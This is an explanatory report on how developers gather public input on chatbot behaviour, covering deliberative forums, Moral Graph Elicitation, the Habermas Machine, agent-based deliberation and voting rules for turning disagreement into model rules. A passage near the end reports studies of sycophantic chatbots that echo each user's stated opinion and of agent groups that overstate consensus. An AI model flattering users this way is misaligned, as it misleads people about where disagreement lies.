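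Some participants still held contradictory views after the weekend. In Brazil, 78 per cent wanted chatbots to limit conversations to friendly companionship, with no romance, but 64 per cent thought users should be free to interact with chatbots in any legal way they liked. At least 42 per cent must have supported both, compared with at least 38 per cent beforehand. A developer that asked only one of these questions could have claimed a mandate for whichever rule it asked about.

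If a chatbot answers the abortion question by setting out both sides, someone has to decide whose views to include. Between 61 and 70 per cent of forum participants in each country wanted it to draw on the user's national organisations, unless those organisations' views conflicted with human rights or marginalised some groups. But this condition could exclude either side, depending on who applies it, because many opponents of abortion believe that it violates the rights of the unborn, and many supporters believe that banning it violates the rights of women.

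### Agents and glasses

Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025) treats the 2024 forum as five separate national deliberations. Participants considered 19 proposals. According to CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, they preferred to actively choose whether an agent remembered their behaviour, and wanted it to ask clarifying questions before producing anything. They were less comfortable with agents completing tasks on their own if this was not transparent. They also supported agents tailored to their culture and responsive to emotional cues.

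The multi-company forum produced similar results. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* lists the companies as Cohere, DoorDash, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and PayPal. Participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of them for medical or financial ones, but became more open to these if the user had to approve the final action. They wanted agents to ask users about their cultural norms instead of guessing from language or location data, according to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*. The announcement does not give results for individual proposals, so readers can't tell how much of this came from deliberating.

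The report on AI glasses is more detailed. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) describes the views of the 319 American participants:

| Proposal | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Glasses record only when the user tells them to | 73% | 86% |
| Glasses decide by themselves what to record | 18% | 16% |
| Workplaces and schools set their own rules | 63% | 80% |
| People decide for themselves in public | 59% | 68% |
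| Governments decide how people use them in public | 32% | 39% |
| No rules for use in public | 36% | 24% |

After deliberating, many participants stopped answering "don't know". Support for letting people decide for themselves in public rose by nine percentage points as undecided answers fell by nine, but the average rating did not change significantly. Support for letting glasses decide what to record barely fell, but opposition rose from 55 to 73 per cent. The control group began with similar opinions, but the report doesn't compare how the two groups changed.

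Participants also agreed more about having rules than about who should make them. Nearly two-thirds opposed having no rules in public, but no majority supported having governments, companies or the AI assistant make them. A majority did support letting people decide according to social norms, but that option leaves the dispute to be settled each time someone objects to being filmed.

### Do people come to like AI more?

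In all ten national samples from 2023 to 2025 for which the lab published figures, more people thought AI had a positive impact on their lives after deliberating than before. The increase was nearly 12 points in Turkey and India but only one point in South Africa. The published figures don't include a control group, but an experiment by Arnesen, Fishkin, Siu and others, listed in CDDRL's *Science and Technology*, did have one. It also found that people became more supportive of using AI in decision-making after learning about specific uses.

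Discussion may not be the main reason for these changes, because the forums also encouraged people to try the technology. In 2023, the share of American participants who had used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot rose from 60 to 71 per cent. In 2025, more than half used a chatbot built from the briefing materials. Participants learned some vocabulary, but afterwards only 13 per cent could identify the kind of data that language models use, and fewer than half knew how AI models learn. People can have useful opinions about being recorded without knowing this, but this knowledge matters more when they are asked, for example, whether to trust a model's summary of a political dispute.

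Opinion also changes between forums. The share of Americans with a positive view rose from 50 to 54 per cent during the 2023 forum, and from 38 to 47 per cent during the 2025 forum. The share before deliberating therefore fell by 12 points between the forums, more than it rose during either one, although the two forums used different samples and were about different products. A company should therefore be careful about relying on an old forum.

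### What the companies did with the results

Meta says in *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI* that the forum guided its user notifications, its approach to chatbot memory and a more neutral default for AI agents. Meta also expects the results to give "lasting direction", but this is optimistic because American opinion has changed since then.

Meta says there was an "overwhelming consensus" that chatbots should use past conversations if users know about it. Between 74 and 84 per cent of participants in each country agreed, but between 67 and 78 per cent had agreed before deliberating, and the change was significantly larger than the control group's only in Spain. Meta could have learned this from an ordinary survey. Deliberation was more informative about using past conversations without users' knowledge, because it turned Americans and Spaniards against the practice after they had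 initially leaned towards it. Meta does not explain which of its decisions would have been different without the forum.

Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* concludes that people in the five countries supported a vision of personalised AI, and links this to the company's plans for "personal superintelligence". It names no product that changed because of the forum. Participants' support depended on transparency and user control, so Meta can't fairly count it as support for personalisation in general.

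After criticism from stakeholders, Meta promised to publish more about how it uses the results, and the lab planned calls to tell past participants what had happened, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*. Both are sensible improvements. Cohere's chief AI officer said the multi-company forum's findings underscored priorities the company already had. The lab planned another forum with more companies for 2026.

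### Looking for the value behind an answer

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, tried a different approach. They object that a principle such as "the AI should always do the right thing" gives a model almost no guidance, and that two people who vote for it may not share a value. Their method, Moral Graph Elicitation, asks what people would pay attention to when choosing a good response:

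1. The researchers pick a context, such as a Christian girl telling a chatbot that she is considering an abortion and asking what to do.
2. A language model interviews each participant about what matters in answering her. It looks for a value, which Klingefjord and colleagues define as a criterion people use in making choices that is not merely a means to something else. If you are choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend, whether it is open is only a practical matter, but whether it allows an intimate conversation reflects a value.
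3. The value goes on a "values card", which describes it concretely.
4. Participants compare two cards and judge which value is wiser in that context.
5. Each judgement becomes a link from one card to the wiser one. Together the links form a "moral graph", in which the values that people judge wisest rise to the top.

A participant who starts from a pro-choice position might end up with a card about encouraging the girl to make her own choice without pushing an agenda. Another who starts from deference to religious authority might end up with a card about helping her find wiser and more experienced people in her life. These two cards are much easier to reconcile than the starting positions.

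Klingefjord and colleagues tested the method with a representative sample of 500 Americans and three deliberately divisive prompts, including one about abortion. Eighty-nine per cent of participants felt well represented, and the same share thought the final graph was fair, even if their own value was not judged the wisest. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often ranked near the top, although nobody had named those people as experts.

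This result is promising for legitimacy, but it doesn't show that people came to agree about abortion. The interview is designed to steer participants away from slogans and ideological commitments, so a participant who thinks abortion is wrong has to express her view as a way of helping someone. The resulting agreement may be real, but it is about a different question. It could help a developer decide how a model should talk to a frightened user, but it wouldn't settle whether the model should give its opinion when a user asks if abortion should be legal.

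The wording may also contribute. The same language model interviews everyone, and its gentle, thoughtful style could make opposing sides' cards sound more alike than the people are. Asking which value is "wiser" may also favour cards that sound open-minded over ones that state a firm duty. Researchers could test this by giving some participants cards in their own words, and by asking others which value the model should follow instead of which is wiser.

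They could also have people use the top card to judge full responses. Helping the girl find someone with more experience sounds acceptable to both sides until the model has to decide whether to suggest her pastor or a doctor at an abortion clinic. If people who endorsed the card split over that choice, much of their agreement would be superficial.

The comparisons can also go in a circle, just as majority votes can. People might judge candour wiser than comfort, comfort wiser than caution, and caution wiser than candour, which would leave no wisest value to train a model on. Klingefjord and colleagues left the training to future work.

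Participants in this method reflected on their own values and judged other people's but did not discuss them with one another, so someone who found a card foolish could not ask its author to defend it.

### Assemblies and dialogues

The Collective Intelligence Project, which worked with Anthropic on Collective Constitutional AI, calls such exercises alignment assemblies. Its *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* argues that AI labs alone should not decide how agents develop. The project also runs Global Dialogues, a series of international surveys about AI. It developed one round closely with the multi-company forum to explore how far people would trust agents, according to its *Frontier AI Agents with collective input*. Where the survey and the forum asked the same questions, comparing the answers could help show which preferences depend on deliberation.

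An earlier project, *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023), asked people about AI assistants before and after a series of activities. Support for a draft policy rose each time after people evaluated its clauses one by one. They may have understood the policy better, or found it awkward to reject after approving most of its parts.

At a workshop on AI regulation in Taiwan, as in the Stanford forums, people changed their minds much more than they converged. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) describes the workshop, which the civic project vTaiwan ran in December 2024. Participants met face to face to discuss the five statements that had most divided people in an online vote on Polis. Fifty-three per cent changed their position on whether AI companies should disclose their algorithms and data, and 30 per cent did so on whether to leave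 AI's effects on industry to the market. But an index of consensus rose only from 0.44 to 0.47 on holding developers responsible for harm, and from 0.41 to 0.43 on preventing stereotypes.

### Would an ordinary survey have given the same answer?

Large majorities in the Collective Constitutional AI project wanted an AI to identify itself as one. In the 2023 forum, only 3 per cent of the American participants thought, after deliberating, that a chatbot didn't need to tell users what it was. Participants disagreed more about how often it should do so. Once, when the user registered, was enough for 39 per cent, while 37 per cent wanted periodic reminders. Deliberation reduced support for the most intrusive rule, a reminder with every reply, from 34 per cent to 19 per cent, but didn't produce a majority for any of the three.

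Other differences between studies have little to do with deliberation. Many participants in OpenAI's survey supported erotica for consenting adults, whereas at least 73 per cent in every country at Meta's 2023 forum wanted chatbots to avoid romantic relationships. At least 68 per cent already wanted this before deliberating, so the wording and the samples probably matter more than deliberation. Someone could also reasonably accept erotica but oppose romantic relationships with chatbots.

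In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) asked 4,088 Americans about 65 proposals from four Deliberative Polls, including 34 from Meta's 2023 forum. Most participants discussed one topic alone with a chatbot for about ten minutes, while a control group chatted about travel. Average opinions tended to shift in the same directions as in the polls. But the gap between Democrats and Republicans, which had narrowed by 0.31 points in the polls, did not narrow after the chats.

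This suggests that people can learn many of the relevant arguments alone but may need one another to move closer together. The comparison is not conclusive, because a weekend is much longer than ten minutes and the polls took place years earlier with different people. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) provides some further support. The gap between the most extreme opinions in each group shrank during discussion in all three versions of the experiment, most of all when AI had first helped participants reflect alone.

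## What happens when an AI mediates or speaks for the participants?

Talking to a chatbot alone did little to bring Democrats and Republicans closer together. An AI mediator, by contrast, is a language model that drafts, summarises or revises statements on behalf of a group, so that people who disagree can look for wording they all accept. Google DeepMind built the best-known example, the Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) describe in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. They named it after Jürgen Habermas, the theorist who argued that people reasoning together under ideal conditions will reach agreement.

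### How the Habermas Machine works

A group of about five people spends roughly 15 minutes on a question, and its members never talk to one another directly. For the abortion question, the process would go like this:

1. Each participant privately writes a paragraph about how the chatbot should respond, usually with reasons.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements. One might favour a summary of both sides, and another might favour declining unless the user insists.
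3. A second model predicts how each participant would rank the drafts, based on what that person wrote.
4. The system treats the predicted rankings as votes and shows the group the drafts that do best. Its aggregation rule stops near-identical drafts from splitting the vote.
5. The participants rank these drafts themselves, which produces a winner.
6. Each participant privately writes a critique of the winner. The system drafts revised statements in response, and the participants rank those.
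7. The participants choose between the first winner and the revised one.

Tessler and colleagues tested the system on 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom, most of them recruited through a crowdsourcing site. To compare it with human mediators, they formed 75 groups of six and randomly made one member of each group the mediator. These mediators received training and earned a bonus whenever the group preferred their statement. Participants preferred the system's statement to the human mediator's 56 per cent of the time.

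The machine's advantage over amateurs was fairly narrow. Outside judges found its statements clearer and more informative, but no better at summarising the opinions fairly or including the minority's view. The stronger argument for the machine is that it does in seconds what takes a person several minutes.

The critiques helped. Participants preferred the revised statement to the original in 64 to 68 per cent of comparisons. To test whether they preferred it only because they had worked on it, Tessler and colleagues ran another experiment in which some of the revised statements ignored the critiques. Participants ranked the statements that used the critiques higher.

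### Did people change their minds or just like the text?

People can like a statement without changing their opinion, so Tessler and colleagues also asked participants for their positions before and after the discussions. They measured group agreement as the difference between the share on one side of an issue and the share on the other. A group split three to two scores 20 points, and a group split four to one scores 60.

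The group agreement score rose by an average of about eight points across three sets of groups, with 1,692 participants. When one person in a group of five moves from the minority to the majority, the score rises by 40 points, so the average gain equals about one such move in every five discussions. In the first set, the share of groups with everyone on the same side rose from 23 to 39 per cent.

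Another 372 people read and rated one another's opinions without a mediator, and their group agreement did not change. This suggests that the group statements had an effect beyond that of seeing other opinions. But the effect may not depend on AI, since opinions in the earlier comparison converged by a similar amount in the discussions where the human mediator's statement won.

The participants' own accounts are harder to interpret. They reported no change of view in 60 per cent of cases, but in 67 per cent they said the final group statement best expressed what they now thought. So in at least 27 per cent of cases (60 + 67 − 100), someone whose view had not changed chose the group's words over their own. The statement may have expressed their opinion better than they had, or it may have been broad enough to fit several opinions. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that people may endorse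 a statement because they think the process was fair, even though they still disagree.

The Habermas Machine produced some substantive agreement and probably some superficial agreement. Applying the winning statements to concrete cases would help distinguish the two.

Tessler and colleagues also held a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to match the UK population. It met for three one-hour sessions and discussed nine questions, without the briefings or expert testimony of a normal assembly. On five of the nine, opinion tended to move the same way across groups. For example, support for reducing the prison population rose from 60 to 75 per cent, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 per cent. Opinion on Brexit did not move. The researchers found no sign that slanted statements had caused the shifts.

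### Who drops out of the summary?

A mediator that looks for wide approval could easily ignore the minority. To check for this, Tessler and colleagues measured where each text stood between the two sides. People in the minority made up 29 per cent of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first group statements. After the critiques, the weight rose to 0.36.

Ordinary AI summaries have no such round of critiques. Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, tested how well 18 models summarised large collections of written opinions. To look more closely at minorities, they asked 1,000 Americans about tariffs and another 1,000 about how AI was changing their lives. They scored how well each summary captured each person's opinion, from 0 to 1.

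Zhu and colleagues defined minorities in two ways. The first group was participants who said their opinion differed from most people's. Summaries captured this group's opinions less well, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. The second group was people who gave unusual reasons or raised unusual topics, whom the researchers identified with software. This group's average scores were lower by 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. When the researchers picked people at random instead, the gap almost disappeared.

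These gaps are small, but so is the 0.07 difference in overall score between the best and worst of the 18 models. The scores are approximate because they came from a model whose ratings correlated only moderately with people's (about 0.48).

The two minorities overlapped by less than 10 per cent, so a developer that protects one may still fail to protect the other. A summary of opinions about the abortion question could report that some people want the chatbot to decline but leave out the one participant who wants this because she thinks such conversations belong with a doctor. Her reason might matter a good deal when the developer decides what the chatbot should do after declining.

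Using an AI mediator can also affect who agrees to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI would facilitate it, especially if they were sceptical of AI. An AI company that used an AI mediator could therefore deter many of the people whose objections it most needs to hear from joining.

### Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders

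The most difficult real-world trial took place during the war in Gaza. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) describes how Konya, Thorburn and colleagues worked with the Alliance for Middle East Peace, a network of peacebuilding organisations, from April to July 2024. They ran separate dialogues with Israeli Jews, with Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza, and with Palestinian citizens of Israel. About 120 people from all three groups then took part in a joint dialogue.

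Participants anonymously answered questions and voted on one another's answers. Software estimated the missing votes and picked answers with support in every group. A version of GPT-4 condensed these into a few clear statements, keeping the participants' own words where it could. People from each side reviewed the drafts, and then all participants voted on them, with no AI involved in the count.

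Konya and colleagues scored each statement by its support in whichever group liked it least, so a large group couldn't outvote a small one. If a statement had 95, 90 and 84 per cent support in three groups, its score would be 84.

Five demands to world leaders scored at least 90 per cent, and participants ranked "an immediate ceasefire and release of all hostages" first. Five messages to people in the region scored between 84 and 96 per cent. Recognising both peoples' right to self-determination, which leaves open where the borders would be, scored highest, and demanding an end to occupation and settlement expansion scored lowest.

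These results are weak evidence about Israelis and Palestinians in general, because the participants were self-selected peacebuilders. Konya and colleagues also had no control group and didn't set out to measure changes of opinion. They may have found agreement that already existed, which was still useful when many people involved doubted there was any. They warn that ranking statements by agreement favours bland ones, though the ceasefire demand was quite specific and still scored 92 per cent.

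One of the most useful discussions was about the disputed word "justification". Israeli participants had said that justifying the attack of 7 October 2023 would cross a red line. When a small group of Israeli and Palestinian organisers reviewed this, some worried that it would also prevent anyone from discussing why the attack had happened. The group settled on a distinction between justifying the attack, meaning claiming it was morally right, and explaining its causes. If a model had replaced "justification" with a softer word that everybody liked, the group might never have realised it needed this distinction.

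### When agents do the talking

Participants in these projects still had to write and vote themselves. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, a study by Anthis, Burke and colleagues published by Google DeepMind in 2026, AI agents took part on people's behalf. Each agent interviewed the person it represented and then discussed a policy with other agents. A separate model, the Policy Writer, drafted and revised the text.

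The study first used simulated people, or personas, whose life stories a language model had written. In 1,000 deliberations, the personas' agents drafted rules for AI swarms, large groups of agents working together. Every deliberation ended at the earliest possible round because the agents already agreed, and the personas were readily satisfied with the text.

The result may show only that language models are agreeable and that a statement can be worded so that almost anyone accepts it, yet a developer that saw only the final statements could have reported 1,000 successes. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) supports the explanation that the models are agreeable. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) argues that anyone who uses such simulations to study public opinion needs evidence that the agents represent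 the population and respond to one another.

Anthis and colleagues therefore switched to a task in which the agents divided a fixed budget among four priorities, including limits on government surveillance and consent for the use of personal data. Giving more to one priority meant giving less to another, so vague wording could no longer hide a disagreement. In a similar exercise for the abortion question, people might divide 100 conversations among declining to answer, giving both sides and stating a view.

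The researchers ran 5,947 of these budget deliberations and measured how close each persona's preferred budget was to the group's:

similarity = 100 − ½ × (the sum of the differences across the four priorities).

Suppose a persona wants to split the money 40–30–20–10 and the group settles on 25–25–25–25. The differences are 15, 5, 5 and 15, so the similarity is 80.

A persona's preferences had more influence on the group's budget in these cases:

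- The persona told its agent to write longer messages.
- It told the agent to be less cooperative.
- It had the agent state its preferred budget in numbers. Exaggerating the numbers also helped, but less than stating them honestly.
- The agent spoke later in the discussion.

Agents based on Claude Opus 5 had more influence than those based on the other four models tested, and agents based on Mistral Large had less. Telling an agent to argue more analytically did not significantly change its influence.

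These results mean that two people with equally good reasons could have unequal influence because one gave better instructions or had a better model. They don't show that a stubborn agent will usually get its way, because with so many deliberations even small effects can be statistically significant. Speaking later was an advantage here, whereas in the anchoring simulations the first speaker had the most influence. Later agents may have benefited because they were responding to a draft that was closer to final.

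### What people thought of their agents

Anthis and colleagues then had 746 Americans try three processes in random order. In one, participants discussed a budget directly with four AI agents that played other people. In another, an agent interviewed them and took their place in the discussion. In the third, a single AI interviewed them and wrote the policy itself. When comparing the three on a scale from 1 to 10, participants rated direct discussion 7.6 on average, being represented by an agent 6.9, and the single AI 6.1.

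The study reports that agents closed 68 per cent of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion, and 82 per cent of the gap in perceived fairness. The 68 per cent figure matches one of three satisfaction measures. The table shows how many standard deviations each process scored above the single AI. The other shares are calculated from rounded figures.

| Measure | Agent | Direct discussion | Share of gap recovered |
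|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction questionnaire | 0.26 | 0.38 | 68% |
| Side-by-side comparison | 0.33 | 0.57 | 58% |
| Satisfaction during the process | 0.08 | 0.20 | 40% |
| Perceived fairness | 0.25 | 0.30 | 82% |

Participants generally thought their agent had represented them accurately, although one felt it had been "steamrolled". They changed their own budgets by an average of 13.9 percentage points when an agent spoke for them and 15.4 points when they took part directly. People therefore still reconsidered their views when an agent represented them, perhaps because the interview made them think.

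None of the three processes included a discussion with other people, so the study can't show whether an agent is a good substitute for meeting a human opponent. Participants were evenly split when asked which they would prefer.

*Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform where AI agents can join discussions without asking their users, using stored information from earlier interviews. The opinions agents wrote this way had an average similarity score of 0.75, compared with 0.65 for opinions based on an interview about the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. The opinions may have reflected the model's usual answer more than the users' views.

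Users can correct their agents at any time, but only 8 of the 91 who had submitted an opinion through the platform's own agents had ever revised one. Some of the others may have been happy with what their agents wrote, but most probably never checked, so a developer shouldn't count their silence as approval.

### More participants or better disagreement?

The best argument for using AI is that ordinary deliberation reaches very few people. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, point out that citizens' assemblies typically have 50 to 200 members and even well-funded Deliberative Polls have only a few hundred. A model can prompt people to reflect, summarise thousands of comments and keep a discussion civil, at little extra cost per person. It can also translate, which would matter a lot to a company with users in nearly every country.

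Enríquez and colleagues distinguish between AI that finds agreement among statements people have written and AI that writes the agreement. They prefer the first, because the second may replace the human reasoning that makes an agreement worth having. The peacebuilders' process combined the two, with human reviews and a human vote to catch mistakes. A vote to accept the wording doesn't establish that everyone understands it in the same way.

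This problem is likely to get worse as groups grow. In a later essay, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, Tessler and several colleagues warn that seeking endorsement from very large groups could produce "short, bland statements". They suggest dividing 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then combining the tables' statements in stages. That would make the process easier to check. But if a fifth of the participants hold a view and are spread evenly, only two people at each table will hold it, and it could disappear from every statement at the first stage.

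Habermolt's results also suggest a conflict between wide appeal and usefulness. Low and colleagues compared ten ways of producing a group statement and found that no method was best at both representing the agents and giving a policymaker something to act on. The evidence is weak, because AI judges did the scoring and their scores differed. When Low and colleagues told a model to be specific, one judge rated the result much less representative than the platform's usual statements, while the other rated it nearly as representative.

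Other critics object to making consensus the goal. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe argues that Habermas did not think deliberation should be steered towards consensus. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, make a related argument about chatbots. Suppose a model agrees with one user that abortion should be legal and with another that it should be banned. Its answers look balanced on average, but neither user has encountered any disagreement.

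Vishwarupe and colleagues want models to state the limits of a view, point out when reasonable people would dispute it, and change position only for a reason. In a small test of two older models, both tended to follow the user's opinion and seldom gave a good reason for changing their own. The researchers concede that someone has to decide which reasons count as good.

Their argument applies to mediators too, because a system that selects statements for their predicted approval is likely to leave out conflicts that would lower it. Developers could design the system differently. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) notes that the Habermas Machine could be prompted to highlight areas of disagreement instead. *Illusion of Alignment* (2026) includes instructions for a model to look for moments when two people seem to agree and then ask a question that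 tests whether they mean the same thing.

This second use of AI seems more valuable for a company writing a behaviour specification. The company can already collect approval for "fair and balanced" with a cheap survey. It would learn more from a mediator that detected two participants using "balanced" differently, asked each of them what the chatbot should say to a particular user, and reported both answers.

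## How can lasting disagreement be turned into rules for a model?

A company may find that two people mean different things by "balanced", but it still has only one model to train. It could keep the principles that every group accepts, follow the majority, take the middle position, give each group a share of the result, or set several defaults and let users choose. The same votes can lead to different rules depending on which method the company uses.

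Suppose 1,000 people vote on three statements about the abortion question, and their voting patterns divide them into groups of 600 and 400.

| Statement | Approval, group of 600 | Approval, group of 400 | Approval, everyone | Polis score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: The model should get the facts about abortion law right | 90% | 85% | 88% | 0.765 |
| B: The model should decline to give its own view | 80% | 30% | 60% | 0.24 |
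| C: The model should give its own view when asked | 20% | 75% | 42% | 0.15 |

B and C contradict each other, but at least 20 people in the smaller group must have approved both. A majority vote adopts A and B.

### Keeping what every group accepts

The last column shows what Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, call group-aware consensus:

score = *P*₁ × *P*₂ × … × *P*ₖ

Each *P* is the estimated share of one opinion group that agrees with the statement. A's score is 0.90 × 0.85, or 0.765. Only A meets the cut-off of 0.723 from Collective Constitutional AI.

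Polis estimates each share by adding one to the number of people who agree and two to the number who voted, then dividing the first by the second. If only three members of a group have voted and all three agree, the estimate is 4/5 instead of 1. With hundreds of votes, the adjustment hardly changes the estimate.

The formula protects minorities. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* explains that one small group united against a statement can keep the statement's score low even if everyone else supports it, which is how the smaller group blocks B in the example.

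But A doesn't cover what the model should do when a user asks for its view, and the filter has removed both statements that do. The developer's staff therefore have to choose between B and C. They can side with the 600 or the 400 and, either way, truthfully report that both groups support the published principle. The filter prevents the larger group from outvoting the smaller one, but it doesn't prevent the developer from siding against the smaller group.

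A high score may also mean very little. Blair, Armstrong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Probably Approximately Consensus* that a statement can win near-universal approval because nobody was disputing it. One example is the statement that most progress in AI has historically come from academia. They would give more weight to approval on subjects that people discuss.

The score also depends on how the software draws the groups. Polis places participants on a two-dimensional map of their votes and looks for two to five clusters. A statement with 85 per cent support in every group scores 0.72 if there are two groups, but only 0.44 if there are five. A fixed cut-off is therefore much stricter when there are more groups.

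Blair, de Raaij and colleagues (2026), in *The Structure of Bridging*, found that multiplying the support rates of different groups can favour the statement that divides them more. For example, two statements might each have 60 supporters in total across a group of 70 people and a group of 30. The first has 60 per cent support in both groups and scores 0.36. The second has the support of all 30 people in the small group but only 30 of the 70 in the large one, yet it scores 0.43. Scoring by the least favourable group, as the peacebuilders' dialogue did, would put the first statement ahead.

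They propose splitting participants by their votes on each of the other statements in turn, rather than relying on a single division. They check how well a statement does among the supporters and opponents of each other statement, then average the results. On real voting data, this was less sensitive to missing votes than Polis's method. It should find common ground more reliably, but it can't create any between B and C.

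A developer could instead keep the contested statements and use them less often. Huang and colleagues mention this as an alternative to their cut-off, with each principle's score determining how often training uses it. In the example, training would use A about 66 per cent of the time, B 21 per cent and C 13 per cent. Training would then reflect the public's disagreement, but it would give the model no guidance on when to follow B and when to follow C.

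### Following the majority

Majority rule settles the contested question. Six hundred people approve of B, so the model declines to give its view. Everyone's vote counts equally, and the staff don't have to supply an answer themselves.

The drawback is that 280 of the 400 people in the smaller group live under a rule they did not approve. They might accept this if they expected to win on other questions, but the same people may lose repeatedly if opinions on those questions are correlated.

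The result also depends on who counts as the public. If the groups had 400 and 600 members instead, with the same percentages, B would have exactly 500 supporters and C would have 530. The majority would adopt A and C, while the Polis scores would stay the same. A chatbot has no electoral roll, so the company could count citizens, users or conversations, and each might produce a different majority.

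### Taking the median

A developer can also choose the option favoured by the people in the middle, if the options fall on a scale such as the earlier one from declining to stating a view. In the meta-agreement example, 34 of 100 people favoured declining, 33 "both sides" and 33 stating a view. If they stand in a line in that order, the two people in the middle both favour "both sides", so that becomes the rule.

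Deliberation gave "both sides", the middle option, a much safer lead. Before deliberation, it would have beaten declining by 52 votes to 48 and stating a view by 53 to 47. Afterward, it would have won by 64 to 36 and 65 to 35.

The median is stable because, when preferences are single-peaked, at least half the voters oppose any move away from it. If someone proposes moving towards declining, everyone whose favourite is "both sides" or stating a view will prefer to keep the median. The same happens in the other direction. People at the ends also can't shift the result by exaggerating. The 34 who want the model to decline could demand that it end the conversation, and the median would still be "both sides".

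None of this holds when people do not share a scale. In the earlier example of a majority cycle, nine people were split evenly between three favourites. Whichever option is in the middle of the scale, whether "both sides" or one of the other two, is the median, so the person who draws the scale chooses the winner.

Combining several medians can also give a result that nobody wanted. Suppose three people all want the model to keep its view to itself with exactly one exception. One would make the exception for debate practice, another for users who have already stated their own view, and the third for users who ask twice. Each exception loses two votes to one, so the model ends up with no exceptions, although all three wanted one.

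A company should therefore check how well the rankings fit a scale before it uses the median, especially on questions that are already political.

### Giving each group a share

Sometimes a developer doesn't need a single winner. If a chatbot summarises opinions about abortion, for instance, it can include several, and the problem is to choose them fairly. Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, combine a language model with social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine people's preferences. To produce five statements from 100 people, their process works like this:

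1. Each participant describes their views in their own words and rates a few sample statements.
2. A language model drafts a statement that some group of 20 participants should all rate as highly as possible.
3. The model predicts how every participant would rate the draft. The 20 with the highest predicted ratings are now represented and leave the pool.
4. The process repeats with those who remain until there are five statements.

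In the example with 1,000 people, each of the five statements would represent 200 people, so the larger group would get about three statements and the smaller group two.

Fish and colleagues prove that this process satisfies a condition they call balanced justified representation. Suppose 20 of the 100 participants would all rate the same statement five out of six. Then at least one of those 20 must be matched with a statement that he or she rates that highly. This guarantee is fairly weak, since the other 19 may be matched with statements they rate lower. It also assumes that the model writes the best possible statement and predicts ratings perfectly. In tests, the model's predictions were off by an average of 0.93 points on the 0-to-6 scale.

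Fish and colleagues used the process to produce five statements from the views of 100 Americans on abortion policy, then showed the statements to another 100. They matched each person in the second group to one statement, with equal numbers per statement, so nobody had to endorse a statement written to satisfy the other side. Of these 100 people, 84 said that their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one felt less than "well" represented.

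*Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (Hafid, Berriche and Cointet, 2026) compared proportional rules with several others for selecting from Americans' opinions about protests. On the two most controversial questions, the researchers counted how many people approved none of the selected opinions. Choosing the most popular opinions did no better than choosing at random, and sometimes worse, because popular opinions tended to be similar. Favouring opinions with support across political groups helped. Proportional rules usually did best when only two or three opinions could be selected.

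No method did best on every measure. Rules that favoured consensus selected more widely acceptable opinions but could miss minority views, while a rule that maximised variety covered the widest range of opinions but didn't guarantee proportional representation. Hafid and colleagues found similar patterns in data from a British online assembly. They used existing votes, some estimated by software, so the study doesn't show how participants would react to the selections.

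A developer can use proportional selection to choose which views belong in a summary, but not to decide whether the model should give a summary at all. The model can't decline and state a view in the same reply. It could choose between them at random, declining in 60 per cent of conversations and giving a view in 40 per cent. Each group would get its share overall, but two people who asked the same question might get a refusal and an opinion, and it would be hard to explain to either of them why that was fair.

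### The voting rule inside the training

A company that adopts none of these rules may still be using one without realising it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard training method, people compare pairs of responses. Software learns to give higher scores to the responses they prefer, and training then makes the model more likely to produce high-scoring responses. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) shows that, under idealised conditions, these scores rank responses as a Borda count would, by how often people prefer each response to a randomly chosen alternative.

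Borda counts reward broad acceptability and can favour bland answers. Adding a near-copy of an answer can also change the winner, and language models produce near-copies constantly. Suppose 60 people prefer a response that declines to state a view and 40 prefer one that states it, so declining wins. Now add a slightly clumsier paraphrase of the stated view, which everyone ranks just below the original. With two points for first place and one for second, declining gets 120 points and the original view gets 60 + 80 = 140, so the view wins although nobody has changed their mind. Researchers have proposed giving less weight to responses that resemble one another, but someone then has to define resemblance.

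Training can also turn a narrow preference into a near-certainty. If 52 people out of 100 prefer one response to another, the gap between the responses' scores is ln(52/48), or about 0.08. Training multiplies the odds of the preferred response by e^(β × gap), where β measures how strongly training favours higher scores. If the two responses were equally likely before training and β is 50, the trained model gives the preferred one 98 per cent of the time.

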